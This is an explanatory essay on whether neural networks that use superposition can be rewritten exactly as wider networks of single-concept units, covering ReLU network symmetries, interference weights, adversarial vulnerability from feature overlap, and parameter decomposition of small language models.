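Units that each read one feature cannot reproduce this function. To measure the interaction between two features, add the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) and subtract those at (1,0) and (0,1). The result is 1 for this neuron, but the terms cancel to 0 for any sum g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), which is all that single-feature units can compute. Such a sum must therefore be wrong by at least ¼ at one of these corners, however many units it uses.

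For boolean features, adding a unit for the pair solves the problem. With real-valued features, the replacement must also crease in the right place. Suppose a network with one hidden layer computes a function that creases along some hyperplane (a line for two features, a plane for three). Finitely many other hyperplanes can't cover this one, so some point on the crease lies on none of the other hyperplanes where neurons switch. Near that point, every neuron that switches elsewhere is linear, so their sum is linear too. At least one neuron must therefore switch on exactly this hyperplane. The argument works in any open region, meaning a set of inputs where each input can vary slightly in every direction without leaving the set.

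Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*, prove a precise version for functions on the whole input space. They define a neuron's kink as the length of its incoming weight vector times its outgoing weight. Two networks with one hidden layer differ by at most a linear function and a constant exactly when their kinks add up to the same total on every hyperplane. Two neurons with opposite kinks on the same hyperplane therefore cancel each other's creases, but neurons on different hyperplanes can't. If a function has creases along n hyperplanes, the smallest network that computes it has n, n + 1 or n + 2 hidden neurons. Two extra neurons are always enough because they can supply any linear function, using t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

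Widening a one-layer network therefore doesn't remove its polysemantic neurons. A neuron's hyperplane determines its weights and bias up to a common factor, so an exact replacement must contain a neuron that weights the same features in the same proportions. Any neurons on new hyperplanes have to cancel out.

The AND-expansion of a shared neuron fails for real-valued features. At every corner of the unit cube, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) equals the sum of the three pairwise ANDs minus the AND of all three. If each AND is replaced by a ReLU unit, the expansion and the shared neuron can differ between the corners. When all three features have strength 0.4, the shared neuron outputs 0.2, but each pair sums to only 0.8, so all the AND units output 0.

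The shared neuron in the absolute-value network has weights 2 and −½, so it creases along the line x₂ = 4x₁. The clean circuit creases only where x₁ or x₂ is 0. Unless another neuron in the original network cancels the extra crease, an exact one-layer equivalent needs a unit that compares the second feature with four times the first. That unit doesn't seem to stand for any single concept, since the factor of 4 comes from how the network happened to share its neurons.

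### What changes when inputs are sparse

Sparse inputs usually don't fill an open region. With three features and at most two active, the admissible inputs lie on the three faces of the unit cube where at least one feature is 0. On the face where x₃ = 0, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the units for the other two pairs output 0. By symmetry, the sum of the three pair units equals the shared neuron on all three faces, at every feature strength.

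The same method works for any neuron and any limit s on the number of active features. The replacement is a sum of copies of the neuron, with suitable positive and negative coefficients. Each copy reads at most s of the neuron's features and keeps the original weights and bias. For a neuron that reads ten features, a limit of two needs at most 45 copies that read a pair, ten that read one feature, and a constant.

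For U-AND, each copy that reads a pair is one of the clean circuit's gates, so its exact equivalent for at most two active features still works with real values and has the same dense connections. But a copy of the neuron with weights 2 and −½ still makes the odd comparison between x₂ and 4x₁. When only those two features are active, their strengths can vary in both directions, so the boundary argument applies within that plane and some unit has to crease there. Sparsity reduces the number of features a unit must read, but it doesn't make the combination of their strengths meaningful.

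### Which networks compute the same function

Reordering the neurons in a layer never changes what a ReLU network computes, nor does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither change makes a polysemantic neuron monosemantic, so the question is whether any other changes preserve the computation.

For one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, found just one further kind, apart from immediate redundancies such as neurons with no effect. It comes from the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) also credits Petzka and colleagues (2020) with a complete account of the one-layer case. Ramakrishnan's example compares these two networks:

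- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6
- ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

Both networks crease along the same three lines, but each neuron in the second fires on the opposite side of its line from the matching neuron in the first. At (0, 0), none of the first network's neurons fires and all three of the second's do, yet both networks output −6. Reversing a neuron changes the function by a linear term, and here the three terms cancel because the neurons' incoming weight vectors add up to zero. The example is a counterexample to an earlier lemma that excluded such cases.

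A random network is very unlikely to have weights that cancel like this. Ramakrishnan proves that networks whose only symmetries are reordering and rescaling are dense, meaning every network has one arbitrarily close to it. In a wider replacement, though, the terms don't need to cancel, since two extra neurons can supply whatever linear function is left over. An exact match on outputs therefore doesn't determine how many units fire on a given input, so sparse activity has to be a separate condition.

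In a deeper network, a first-layer neuron creases the function along a whole hyperplane, but a second-layer neuron's crease can bend where it crosses a first-layer crease. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, use these bends to work out which layer a crease belongs to. Their theorem covers networks with one output, at least two neurons in the last hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before it. For every such architecture, they construct a network whose outputs on a bounded open region determine its weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling of the neurons.

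The theorem guarantees one specially built network for each architecture but does not show that trained networks resemble it. The result covers only comparisons between that network and others with the same layer widths, excluding some degenerate ones, so it does not rule out a wider equivalent.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that a randomly drawn network has a nonzero chance of having further equivalents. For instance, if a neuron in a deeper layer receives a negative total on every input, small changes to its weights do not change the network's output. When a network has no further equivalents, the paper finds that its weights can often be recovered from its outputs, up to reordering and rescaling. The function then determines which inputs each neuron mixes and in what proportions.

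*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) proves that every architecture in which no layer is narrower than the input has some weights whose only symmetries are reordering and rescaling neurons. In experiments on newly initialized networks, the estimated probability of having only these symmetries fell towards 0 as depth increased, and rose towards 1 as width and input dimension increased. Depth therefore gives a network more ways to compute the same function, though these results are about changing the weights within one architecture.

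### What extra layers make possible

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, describe every way in which two deep ReLU networks can compute the same function. Łukasiewicz logic extends true and false to all values between 0 and 1. Its AND is ReLU(x + y − 1), its OR is min(1, x + y), and its negation is 1 − x. If two networks with integer weights, outputs between 0 and 1 and no degenerate parts are equal on the whole unit cube, the logic's axioms can turn one into the other in a finite number of steps. They extend this to real weights by adding axioms for multiplying by a number.

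One of these axioms says that the grouping of ANDs doesn't matter. In terms of neurons, it gives

ReLU(x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 1) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

for all strengths between 0 and 1. The right side is one neuron that reads three features. The left side uses two layers of neurons, each with only two inputs, and no first-layer neuron has its crease where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 2. The conclusion for one hidden layer, that a replacement must contain a neuron with the same mixture of features, therefore doesn't hold for deeper replacements. All that remains is that some neuron, in some layer, must be switching at every point on a crease.

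The shared neuron that failed at strength 0.4 also has an exact deep equivalent:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) = (x₁ AND x₂) + ((x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃).

When all three strengths are 0.4, the first AND is 0 and the OR is 0.8, so the second AND is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, which is correct. Each further input feature adds one term, the AND of that feature with the OR of all the earlier ones. A neuron with ten features becomes a sum of nine ANDs, with additional units to carry values forward. The match is exact at every strength and for any number of active features.

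This equivalent is small, but if the ten features are unrelated, a unit for "any of the first five" depends on the order in which they are listed. Zhang and Bölcskei's theorem doesn't cover what a unit means or limit the size of the equivalent network.

Familiar simplifications from boolean logic can fail when features take real values. Łukasiewicz logic becomes boolean if we add the rule that x OR x equals x, but without that rule, a feature with strength 0.4 gives 0.4 OR 0.4 = 0.8. Counting the same weakly present feature twice makes it look stronger, which can't happen when every feature is 0 or 1.

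Extra layers are sometimes necessary. Consider ReLU(min(x₁, x₂) − ½), which measures how far the weaker of two features exceeds ½. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) includes a test for whether one hidden layer can compute a function g near a point P. If it can, g(P + v) − g(P − v) must be linear in v for small v. At P = (½, ½), this difference is 0 for v = (0.1, 0) and v = (0, 0.1), so linearity would make it 0 for their sum, (0.1, 0.1), but it is 0.1. Therefore no network with one hidden layer, however wide, can match this function near P.

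Equivalents can be just as hard to find when the activation function is smooth and has no creases. Phuong and Lampert recount a 1994 result by Fefferman and Markel for networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The input-output function of such a network determines its architecture and weights, apart from reorderings and sign flips. So under the theorem's conditions, a wider tanh network can't compute the same function.

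By contrast, neurons that square their totals still split into units that read one or two features, as they do with boolean features, because

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² = (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ + x₃)² + (x₂ + x₃)² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃².

Real-valued inputs alone therefore don't prevent an exact equivalent.

### Why a noisy real value cannot be restored

Even if an equivalent network exists, it may have to reproduce a great deal of interference. Adler and Shavit's boolean network avoids this by removing interference before it reaches the output, but this method doesn't work for real-valued features.

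Suppose interference can raise or lower a reading by up to 0.1. True values of 0.5 and 0.7 can then both read as 0.6. Any correction based only on the reading has to return a single answer for 0.6, and that answer is at least 0.1 away from one of the two true values. So no such correction, however many neurons or layers it uses, can have a smaller worst-case error than the uncorrected reading.

The thresholding function T doubles small errors in readings between 0.25 and 0.75, where its slope is 2. If the correct reading is 0.5, T leaves it unchanged, but it turns a reading of 0.55 into 0.6, so the error grows from 0.05 to 0.1.

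The argument assumes that the correction uses only this one reading. Interference is a fixed function of the other active features, and the rest of the layer may contain enough information to undo it. If at most s features are active and any 2s feature directions are linearly independent, different inputs always produce different activations, and a large enough ReLU network can recover every strength exactly. But the obvious way to do this gives each feature its own unit, which loses the savings from sharing neurons.

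Values on a finite grid avoid this problem. If every strength is a multiple of 0.1, two different true values can't produce the same reading as long as errors stay below 0.05. A staircase function built from ReLUs can then return each reading to the correct level. But a finer grid needs more accurate readings. In constructions where errors shrink with the square root of the width, going from two levels to eleven cuts the tolerance to a tenth and multiplies the required width by 100. The grid on which computers store numbers is too fine to help. In 16-bit half-precision format, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so interference would have to stay below about 0.00025.

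Zero is a useful exception. If an active feature always has a strength of at least 0.5 and errors never exceed 0.1, the function

(4/3)ReLU(z − 0.1) − (1/3)ReLU(z − 0.4)

returns exactly 0 for every inactive feature. It leaves any reading of 0.4 or more unchanged, so an active feature keeps whatever error it has. A network can thus clean up everything that is switched off, even though it can't correct the strengths of what is switched on.

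### Many small circuits in one network

A general construction for real-valued computation in superposition relies on this difference. It compresses T small networks, or circuits, into one large network. Each circuit has d neurons per layer, and the large network has D, fewer than the Td the circuits would need separately. At most z circuits are active on any input, and all the values in an inactive circuit should be 0.

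The large network copies each circuit neuron onto S of its own neurons and averages them to read back the circuit neuron's value. Neurons from the same circuit never share a large-network neuron, and two neurons from different circuits share at most one. An active neuron can therefore change the reading of a neuron in another circuit by at most 1/S of the active neuron's value.

The large network's weight matrix is the sum of the weights of all T circuits, spread over these copies. Inactive circuits can interfere with active ones because their weights remain in this matrix even when their values are 0. When an active circuit leaks a small value into an inactive one, the inactive circuit's weights process the leak and write the result onto neurons that active circuits may be using.

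An earlier version of the construction calculated the error for one layer correctly, but its errors grew too fast over several layers. Each large-network neuron serves about STd/D circuit neurons, so it can collect that many independent errors. Averaging over S neurons then leaves about √(Td/D) times the error of an inactive circuit. Since Td is larger than D, this factor is above 1, so the error would grow at every layer and soon exceed the signal.

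The corrected version uses the flat part of the ReLU to stop the repetition. If a small disturbance isn't enough to switch on an inactive circuit, any neuron that serves only inactive circuits stays at 0 and passes nothing on. Noise can then get through only on the neurons of active circuits, which have to stay on to carry the signal and so pass the noise along with it.

Three kinds of error remain. The sizes in the table are relative to the circuits' own values and leave out constants. The last column uses T = 557, d = 4, D = 1,000 and one active circuit.

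| Error | Cause | Typical size | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | An active circuit leaks into one that shares its neurons | √(zd/D) in an inactive circuit | 0.06 |
| Propagation | Inactive circuits' weights send leaked values back into active ones | √(zTd²/D²) per layer, from the second layer on | 0.09 |
| Switching | Interference turns a neuron on or off when it shouldn't | Negligible while the other errors are small | – |

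Propagation is the largest of these for active circuits. Its contributions from different layers are roughly independent, so after l layers they add up to about √(l − 1) times the size in the table. The construction works only if √(zTd²/D²) is small. The T circuits together have about Td² weights per layer and the large network has D², so the circuits must have far fewer weights in total than the network.

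Keeping every circuit accurate on every input is harder, because some circuits will by chance have larger errors than most. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this requirement limits T to about D²/(z²d²). The number of circuits can then grow with the square of the width, much as the number of ANDs does in Adler and Shavit's network.

### A test with rotations

The construction was tested with hand-set weights in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. The network held 557 circuits of width 4, so 2,228 circuit neurons shared 1,000 real ones. Each circuit neuron had six copies. Every circuit stored a point in the plane and rotated it by its own fixed angle five times, once per layer.

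A plain rotation wouldn't have worked, because it turns a small error into an equally large error and never into 0. Each circuit therefore also had an on-indicator, a boolean value α that is 1 if the circuit is active. Each coordinate of the new point was

ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α,

where r is the rotated coordinate. With α = 1, this is ReLU(r + 1) − 1, which equals r because r is never below −1. With α = 0, r should be 0 and the total before the ReLU is −1, so small leaks don't switch the neuron on. Two further neurons cleaned the on-indicator at each layer with the thresholding function T. The rotated point had no such protection. To correct it in the same way, the researchers would have had to restrict it to a finite set of angles.

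All points started at distance 1 from the centre, so a circuit with an error of 1 or more did no better than one that always output the centre. The table shows how many of the five rotations stayed below an error of 1.

| Active circuits | Average error below 1 | Every circuit's error below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First four | First two |
| 2 | First three | First one |
| 3 | First three | None |

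The second column uses the mean squared error. The researchers tested every case with one active circuit, and 55,700 random combinations each for two and three active circuits, so untested combinations could have larger errors.

The theory fitted the early layers but then failed badly. For the fifth rotation with one active circuit, the researchers' formula predicts a mean squared error of about 0.03, but the measured error was no better than the baseline of 1. The formula assumes that inactive circuits stay off. But once noise switches some of them on, they open more neurons to noise, which switches on more circuits. The researchers called this cascade a "seizure" and think it starts in the on-indicators of inactive circuits.

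The six copies may explain why more active circuits make this more likely. In the first layer, one active circuit can raise an inactive on-indicator by at most 1/6 (about 0.17), which T removes completely. Two can raise it by 2/6 (about 0.33), which is above T's limit of 0.25.

One of the researchers later said that the construction works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit and D is the width of the network. With circuits of width 4, a network of width 1,000 can hold about 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. A network of width 10,000 can hold about 25,000, ten times as many as would fit separately. As with U-AND, superposition lets a network hold more circuits only when the network is large.

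It is unclear whether trained models come close to these limits. One of the researchers reports that when the weights of models such as GPT-2 Small were split into independent parts, a layer rarely had more parts than neurons, though these results are very early. A model can also use one mechanism for several facts. For example, it doesn't need two separate ways to produce "Paris" to complete both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is". If this is typical, a clean counterpart of such a model might not need to be much wider than the model itself.

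### Exact results with one active circuit

A different arrangement computes real values with no error when exactly one circuit is active. It divides a layer of D neurons into D/d blocks of d neurons and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks, i and j. The circuit's values start in block i. The first layer of weights moves them to block j, the second moves them back to block i, and so on. At each step, the network gives the neurons outside the destination block a bias negative enough to make them output 0.

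The network can hold one circuit for each ordered pair of blocks, or (D/d)² circuits. With D = 1,024 and d = 8, it has 128 blocks and room for 16,384 circuits, which would need 131,072 neurons per layer if they were separate. Extra neurons have to identify the two blocks, and with an efficient code for this, the total width is 1,024 + 128 + 7 = 1,159. The design's inventor tested a similar version with a single layer and a width of 1,280. Deeper circuits need two more layers than they would on their own.

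This doesn't contradict the argument about noisy values, because the design prevents interference instead of repairing it. Every block takes part in many circuits, but values from different circuits never mix. The network therefore has an exact equivalent made of 16,384 separate circuits, which gives the same output at every real strength whenever one circuit is active. This equivalent is about 113 times as wide as the original network. At most eight of its circuit units fire in any layer, and each unit has connections only within its own circuit. Whether each unit stands for one concept depends entirely on the circuits the network was built from.

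With this approach, the network can't run two circuits at once. If one circuit goes from block 1 to block 2 and another from block 3 to block 4, both destination blocks have to be open. Block 2 then also receives values from block 3, through the weights of a circuit that should be off, and block 4 receives values from block 1. The input must also specify which circuit to run, whereas a trained model would usually have to determine that during the computation.

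## Whether an equivalent should reproduce the interference

An exact equivalent has to copy the original network's mistakes, which accounts for most of its extra units and connections. Someone who wants to understand the network might prefer to leave the mistakes out. That makes sense if they are only noise, but not if they determine what the network does on unusual inputs.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

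Olah and colleagues distinguish the weights in a lifted network that belong to the clean circuit from what they call interference weights, which exist only because features share dimensions. Their note is preliminary, and they advise low confidence in all its claims.

The note defines interference in two ways. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight and its ideal value, the one it has in the clean circuit. Under the second, a weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

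These definitions give different results even for the pentagon, where the weight from a feature to its own unit is 1.447, compared with 1 in the clean circuit. Under the first definition, the extra 0.447 is interference. Under the second, the whole weight is real, because without it the unit stays off when only its own feature is active.

The weight from feature 2 to the unit for feature 1 is 0.447, and its ideal value is 0, so all of it is interference under the first definition. Under the second, whether it is interference depends on how often three features occur together. With one or two features active, removing the weight never makes the reading of feature 1 worse and sometimes corrects it. But when features 1, 2 and 3 are all active, the reading is 0.276 with the weight and 0 without it, so the weight helps.

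### Telling the two kinds apart

In the note's first model, 100 features share 20 dimensions. Olah and colleagues stopped training it early because its weights then looked more like those in an actual language model. As in the fully trained version, only the real weights were consistent between two runs, so comparing runs would be enough to find them.

Real weights are harder to separate from interference in real language models. In an earlier language model, a feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) had real and interference weights of similar sizes, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues built their second model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, to reproduce this overlap. Its clean circuit has eight separate blocks, and about 10% of the possible connections within each block exist, with strengths between 0 and 1. Each feature is active 30% of the time,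 so about 38 are active at once, more than twice the number of dimensions. This makes the overlap easy to produce, but the model is much less sparse than those in which superposition works well.

Both definitions are too expensive to apply to every weight in a large model, so the note tests four cheap substitutes:

- the size of the weight
- its average contribution to the feature it feeds
- the same contribution, weighted towards cases where that feature is strongly active
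- how often the weight contributes anything

Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and checked how well each substitute picked out those weights. The results looked much more promising when they scored the substitutes by how much of the total benefit to the loss they kept, instead of by how many real weights they found. Many real weights contribute very little to that benefit, so missing them barely lowers the score. This doesn't help with an exact equivalent, because missing any weight that affects an output breaks the equality.

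### Interference weights in a trained transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies the second definition to a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. It expands the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens, with a correction for errors in the extracted features. One of these weights raises the score of "utions" as the next token when the input token is "IN". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes it worse.

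Interference rarely has much effect, because other parts of the network usually outweigh it. Turner and colleagues therefore separately measure a weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. The "utions" weight is the largest of the weights from "IN", but its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective ones.

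Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. These increases are small for an explanation, but the pruned model is still a different function. Only about 5% of the weights had an estimated effect of exactly zero on the text that Turner and colleagues sampled, so an exact equivalent built on the same features could not just drop the other 95%.

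Pruning didn't produce a clean circuit either. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. At that rate, pruning the whole expanded model would leave well over 100 million weights. Only the most effective weights were consistently helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of features would allow a sparser description. If so, some of the density comes from the choice of features rather than from interference.

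### Whether interference is safe to ignore

Olah and colleagues describe interference weights as essentially noise, because they either raise the training loss or have no effect on it. If someone could train the lifted network directly, these weights would mostly disappear. But they caution that training might also change the features, put new ones into superposition, or add useful connections that the compressed network had no room for. The network would then be better, but comparing it with the original would not reliably show which parts of the original were noise.

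For alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, they lean towards studying only the real weights. This is most plausible for behaviour that needs many weights to work together, such as carrying out a deceptive plan, because training is unlikely to build such a mechanism from weights it doesn't select for. But they write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they are not fully convinced of it.

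But interference weights are real connections that affect the network's outputs. Under the second definition, a weight is harmless or harmful only on average over the training data. Turner and colleagues found that a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so removing it makes the network worse on some tokens and better on others. And paths that override a weight's effect on ordinary text might not do so on an input unlike anything in training.

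The disagreement is therefore mostly about which inputs matter. The clean circuit may be accurate enough for claims about typical behaviour, but it is less likely to match the network on inputs that an attacker designed to exploit the network's errors.

### Adversarial examples as a test

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In a storage network without superposition, the unit for feature 1 has a weight of 1 from its own feature and 0 from all others. Elhage and colleagues point out that with superposition, many of those zeros become small positive or negative numbers, and an attacker can use all of them at once.

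Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions, with directions of length 1 spread evenly in space. The squares of the 99 unwanted weights into any one unit then add up to 100/20 − 1 = 4. If an attacker changes the other 99 features in proportion to these weights, the unit's total moves by twice the length of the change. A change of length 0.1, which alters each feature by about 0.01 on average, therefore moves the total by 0.2, while the total in the clean circuit stays the same.

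Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's length, and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. The calculation above gives the same relationship if the attacker may also change feature 1, since the largest squared shift is then 100/20 = 5 times what it would be without superposition.

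This kind of attack makes almost every feature slightly active, so the attacked inputs are not sparse. An exact equivalent meant for studying attacks has to match the network on these inputs, but most constructions of exact equivalents rely on excluding them.

Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing explanations that don't involve it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make a stronger case for its role. They trained 30 small networks at different levels of sparsity and confirmed that vulnerability rises with superposition, apart from a dip when features form opposed pairs. Training networks on attacked inputs as well as clean ones reduced superposition. These networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict,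 so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis also tested whether more robust versions of a larger model had less superposition, but they could not reduce superposition directly to see whether the model became more robust. They used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap less.

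They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active at once. In the network's last stage, a strong attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features together. A weaker, one-step attack raised it only from 126 to 128.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled superposition more directly by forcing the information about each image's class through a narrow layer. In a synthetic task with as many dimensions as classes, none of their 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks did succeed, and they closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between class features.

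They tested the same idea on vision transformers trained to sort images into ten classes. When an attack makes the model mistake a truck for a car, it also changes the scores for horse, ship and the other classes. With a two-dimensional layer, the overlaps between class features predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. This fits the paper's conclusion that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The two-dimensional layer was an extreme case, since it reduced accuracy from 89% to 59%.

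Stevinson and colleagues' results also weaken the idea that interference is only noise. The overlaps between classes were very similar in models trained from different random seeds, and related classes such as cats and dogs had similar directions. In their synthetic task, the arrangement varied between runs when the inputs were independent, but hardly at all when they were strongly correlated. This supports the earlier explanation for why interference weights differed between Olah and colleagues' runs.

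So interference can change a network's answers, and an attacker can exploit it. Both newer studies used fairly small image classifiers, so it is still unknown how much interference contributes in large language models.

### Splitting the weights instead of widening the network

Researchers sometimes need the circuit without the interference and sometimes need the network as it is. Parameter decomposition is meant to serve both purposes. It keeps every layer at its original width and writes the weights as a sum of components, most of which can be removed on any given input without changing the output.

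The two-feature code h = f₁ − f₂ shows how this could work. Its weights, (1, −1), are the sum of (1, 0) and (0, −1). If only the first feature is active, removing the second component leaves the readings at (1, 0). If both features are active, the network needs both components, which cancel and give the usual wrong output, (0, 0). Each component belongs to one feature, but together they reproduce the original exactly, including its error.

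Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained components to meet three requirements:

1. Their sum should match the network's weights.
2. A few of them should be enough to reproduce the network's output on each input.
3. Each should be simple, which means that it involves few layers and few directions within each layer.

For each input, the method estimates how strongly every component influences the output. It then keeps only the most influential ones and trains them to give the right output by themselves.

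In Elhage and colleagues' storage model, each component matched one feature, up to a small error. In another model, which seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, each component matched one function. Bhagat and colleagues later traced that model's advantage to a linear mixture in its target, so it is weaker evidence that the method can untangle computation in superposition.

In this first version, the sum only approximated the original weights, because training made the squared difference between them small but did not eliminate it. The method was also slow and sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that this newer version uses smaller pieces, called rank-one subcomponents, and learns to predict which of them matter on each input. Each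 subcomponent reads one direction in a layer's input and writes to one direction in its output.

### How exact the sum is

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a third version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They made the sum exact by adding to each layer a leftover matrix containing whatever the subcomponents don't account for. Such a matrix would make even a poor decomposition exact, so exactness alone is weak evidence that the subcomponents are good. They therefore trained the leftover to be small and treated it as something the model should never need.

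The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, and on average 205 of them matter at each position in a text. The table gives the model's loss with the leftover removed.

| Weights used | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

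The model is almost as good as the original when it uses all the subcomponents. When it uses only the ones that supposedly matter, its loss is 2.94, which the original reached after about 12% of its training. The exact version therefore needs every subcomponent and the leftover, while the version short enough to read is an approximation.

Bushnaq and colleagues also test the decomposition against attacks, but on its weights instead of its inputs. If a subcomponent is really unimportant on some input, weakening or removing it should make no difference, whatever happens to the other unimportant ones. This rules out calling two subcomponents unimportant just because they cancel when both are present. During training, an optimizer searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

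After 20 steps of this search, the average KL divergence from the original predictions, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, was 0.83 nats. After 160 steps it was 25 nats, so the predictions had little in common with the originals. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable. Even so, these results make it hard to accept that the unimportant subcomponents are irrelevant in every combination. The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". That seems optimistic if the goal is to prove that a model will never behave in a certain way.

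### Whether a component is a single-concept unit

Many of the subcomponents have recognizable roles. For example, one in an attention layer responds to certain linking verbs, and combines with another to detect "it" followed by such a verb. But a subcomponent is part of the weights, not a unit with its own activation function, and the neurons it feeds are still shared.

The neuron with weights 2 and −½ splits exactly into the components (2, 0) and (0, −½), one per feature. As shown earlier, giving each feature its own ReLU would change the result. The decomposition gives the right result only because the shared neuron still adds the two contributions before applying its ReLU. The interference therefore remains in how the components interact, which a list of components doesn't show. Turner and colleagues expect a similar problem between layers, because the effective weights from one component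 to the next also pass through shared dimensions.

Some of the subcomponents are not single-concept even as parts of the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a few took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the subcomponent's direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

They also describe a case where nothing in the method favors separating different circuits. It resembles the block design in the previous section, with 64 small circuits sharing layers of 21 neurons and only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that start or end at the same neurons, and the weights of each group add up to a single rank-one matrix. Using one subcomponent per group therefore requires as few active subcomponents as using one per circuit.

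To discourage such mergers, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs on which a subcomponent matters. If it matters fully on f inputs, the penalty is proportional to f × log₂(1 + f). This gives about 7,700 for one subcomponent that serves eight circuits on 100 inputs each, but a lower total of about 5,300 for eight separate subcomponents. The penalty makes separation more likely but can't guarantee it.

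Olah and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a weight serving several features may not be the sum of those features' separate weights at all. Suppose a network has to double each of two features and stores them as h = f₁ − f₂. Multiplying h by 2 doubles both. If only the first feature is active, at a value of 1, 2h is 2. If only the second is active, at the same value, 2h is −2, which represents a value of 2 for the second feature. The clean circuit has a separate weight of 2 for each feature, and these sum to 4, but the compressed network has a single weight of 2. In this case, combining the features' weights looks more like taking the maximum than adding.

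A decomposition could split the weight of 2 into 1 + 1, but neither half would double a feature alone, so the network would need both halves whichever feature was active. It could also keep the weight whole, as one component serving both features. The subcomponents that do different things for opposite inputs look much like this second option, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't make the connection. Olah and colleagues accept that it is tempting to call a weight the meaningful unit when two features share it completely, but they find this less natural when features share weights only partly, as in their model with 128 features. A wider network can give each feature its own weight of 2, but two components that each double a feature can't add up to the original layer's single weight of 2.

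## How closely wider replacements match trained networks

The exact equivalents in earlier sections replace networks with hand-chosen weights. Training produces messier weights, and none of the replacements researchers have tried on trained networks match the original exactly without a correction taken from it.

### Trained universal-AND networks

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on U-AND, the task of computing the AND of every pair of features. In the main version, exactly three of 100 features were active at a time, and the network had 1,000 shared neurons with a linear readout for each pair. Most pairs have no active feature on a given input, so Newgas weighted the loss to make pairs with zero, one and two active features count equally.

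In the theoretical construction, most connections have a weight of 0, but in the trained networks every neuron took input from every feature and contributed to every output. Each neuron used only two weight values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern in which features got which value.

The readout for a pair of features follows almost the same rule as the earlier readout for an untrained layer. It adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the others. Newgas found a similar readout after freezing the first layer at random values.

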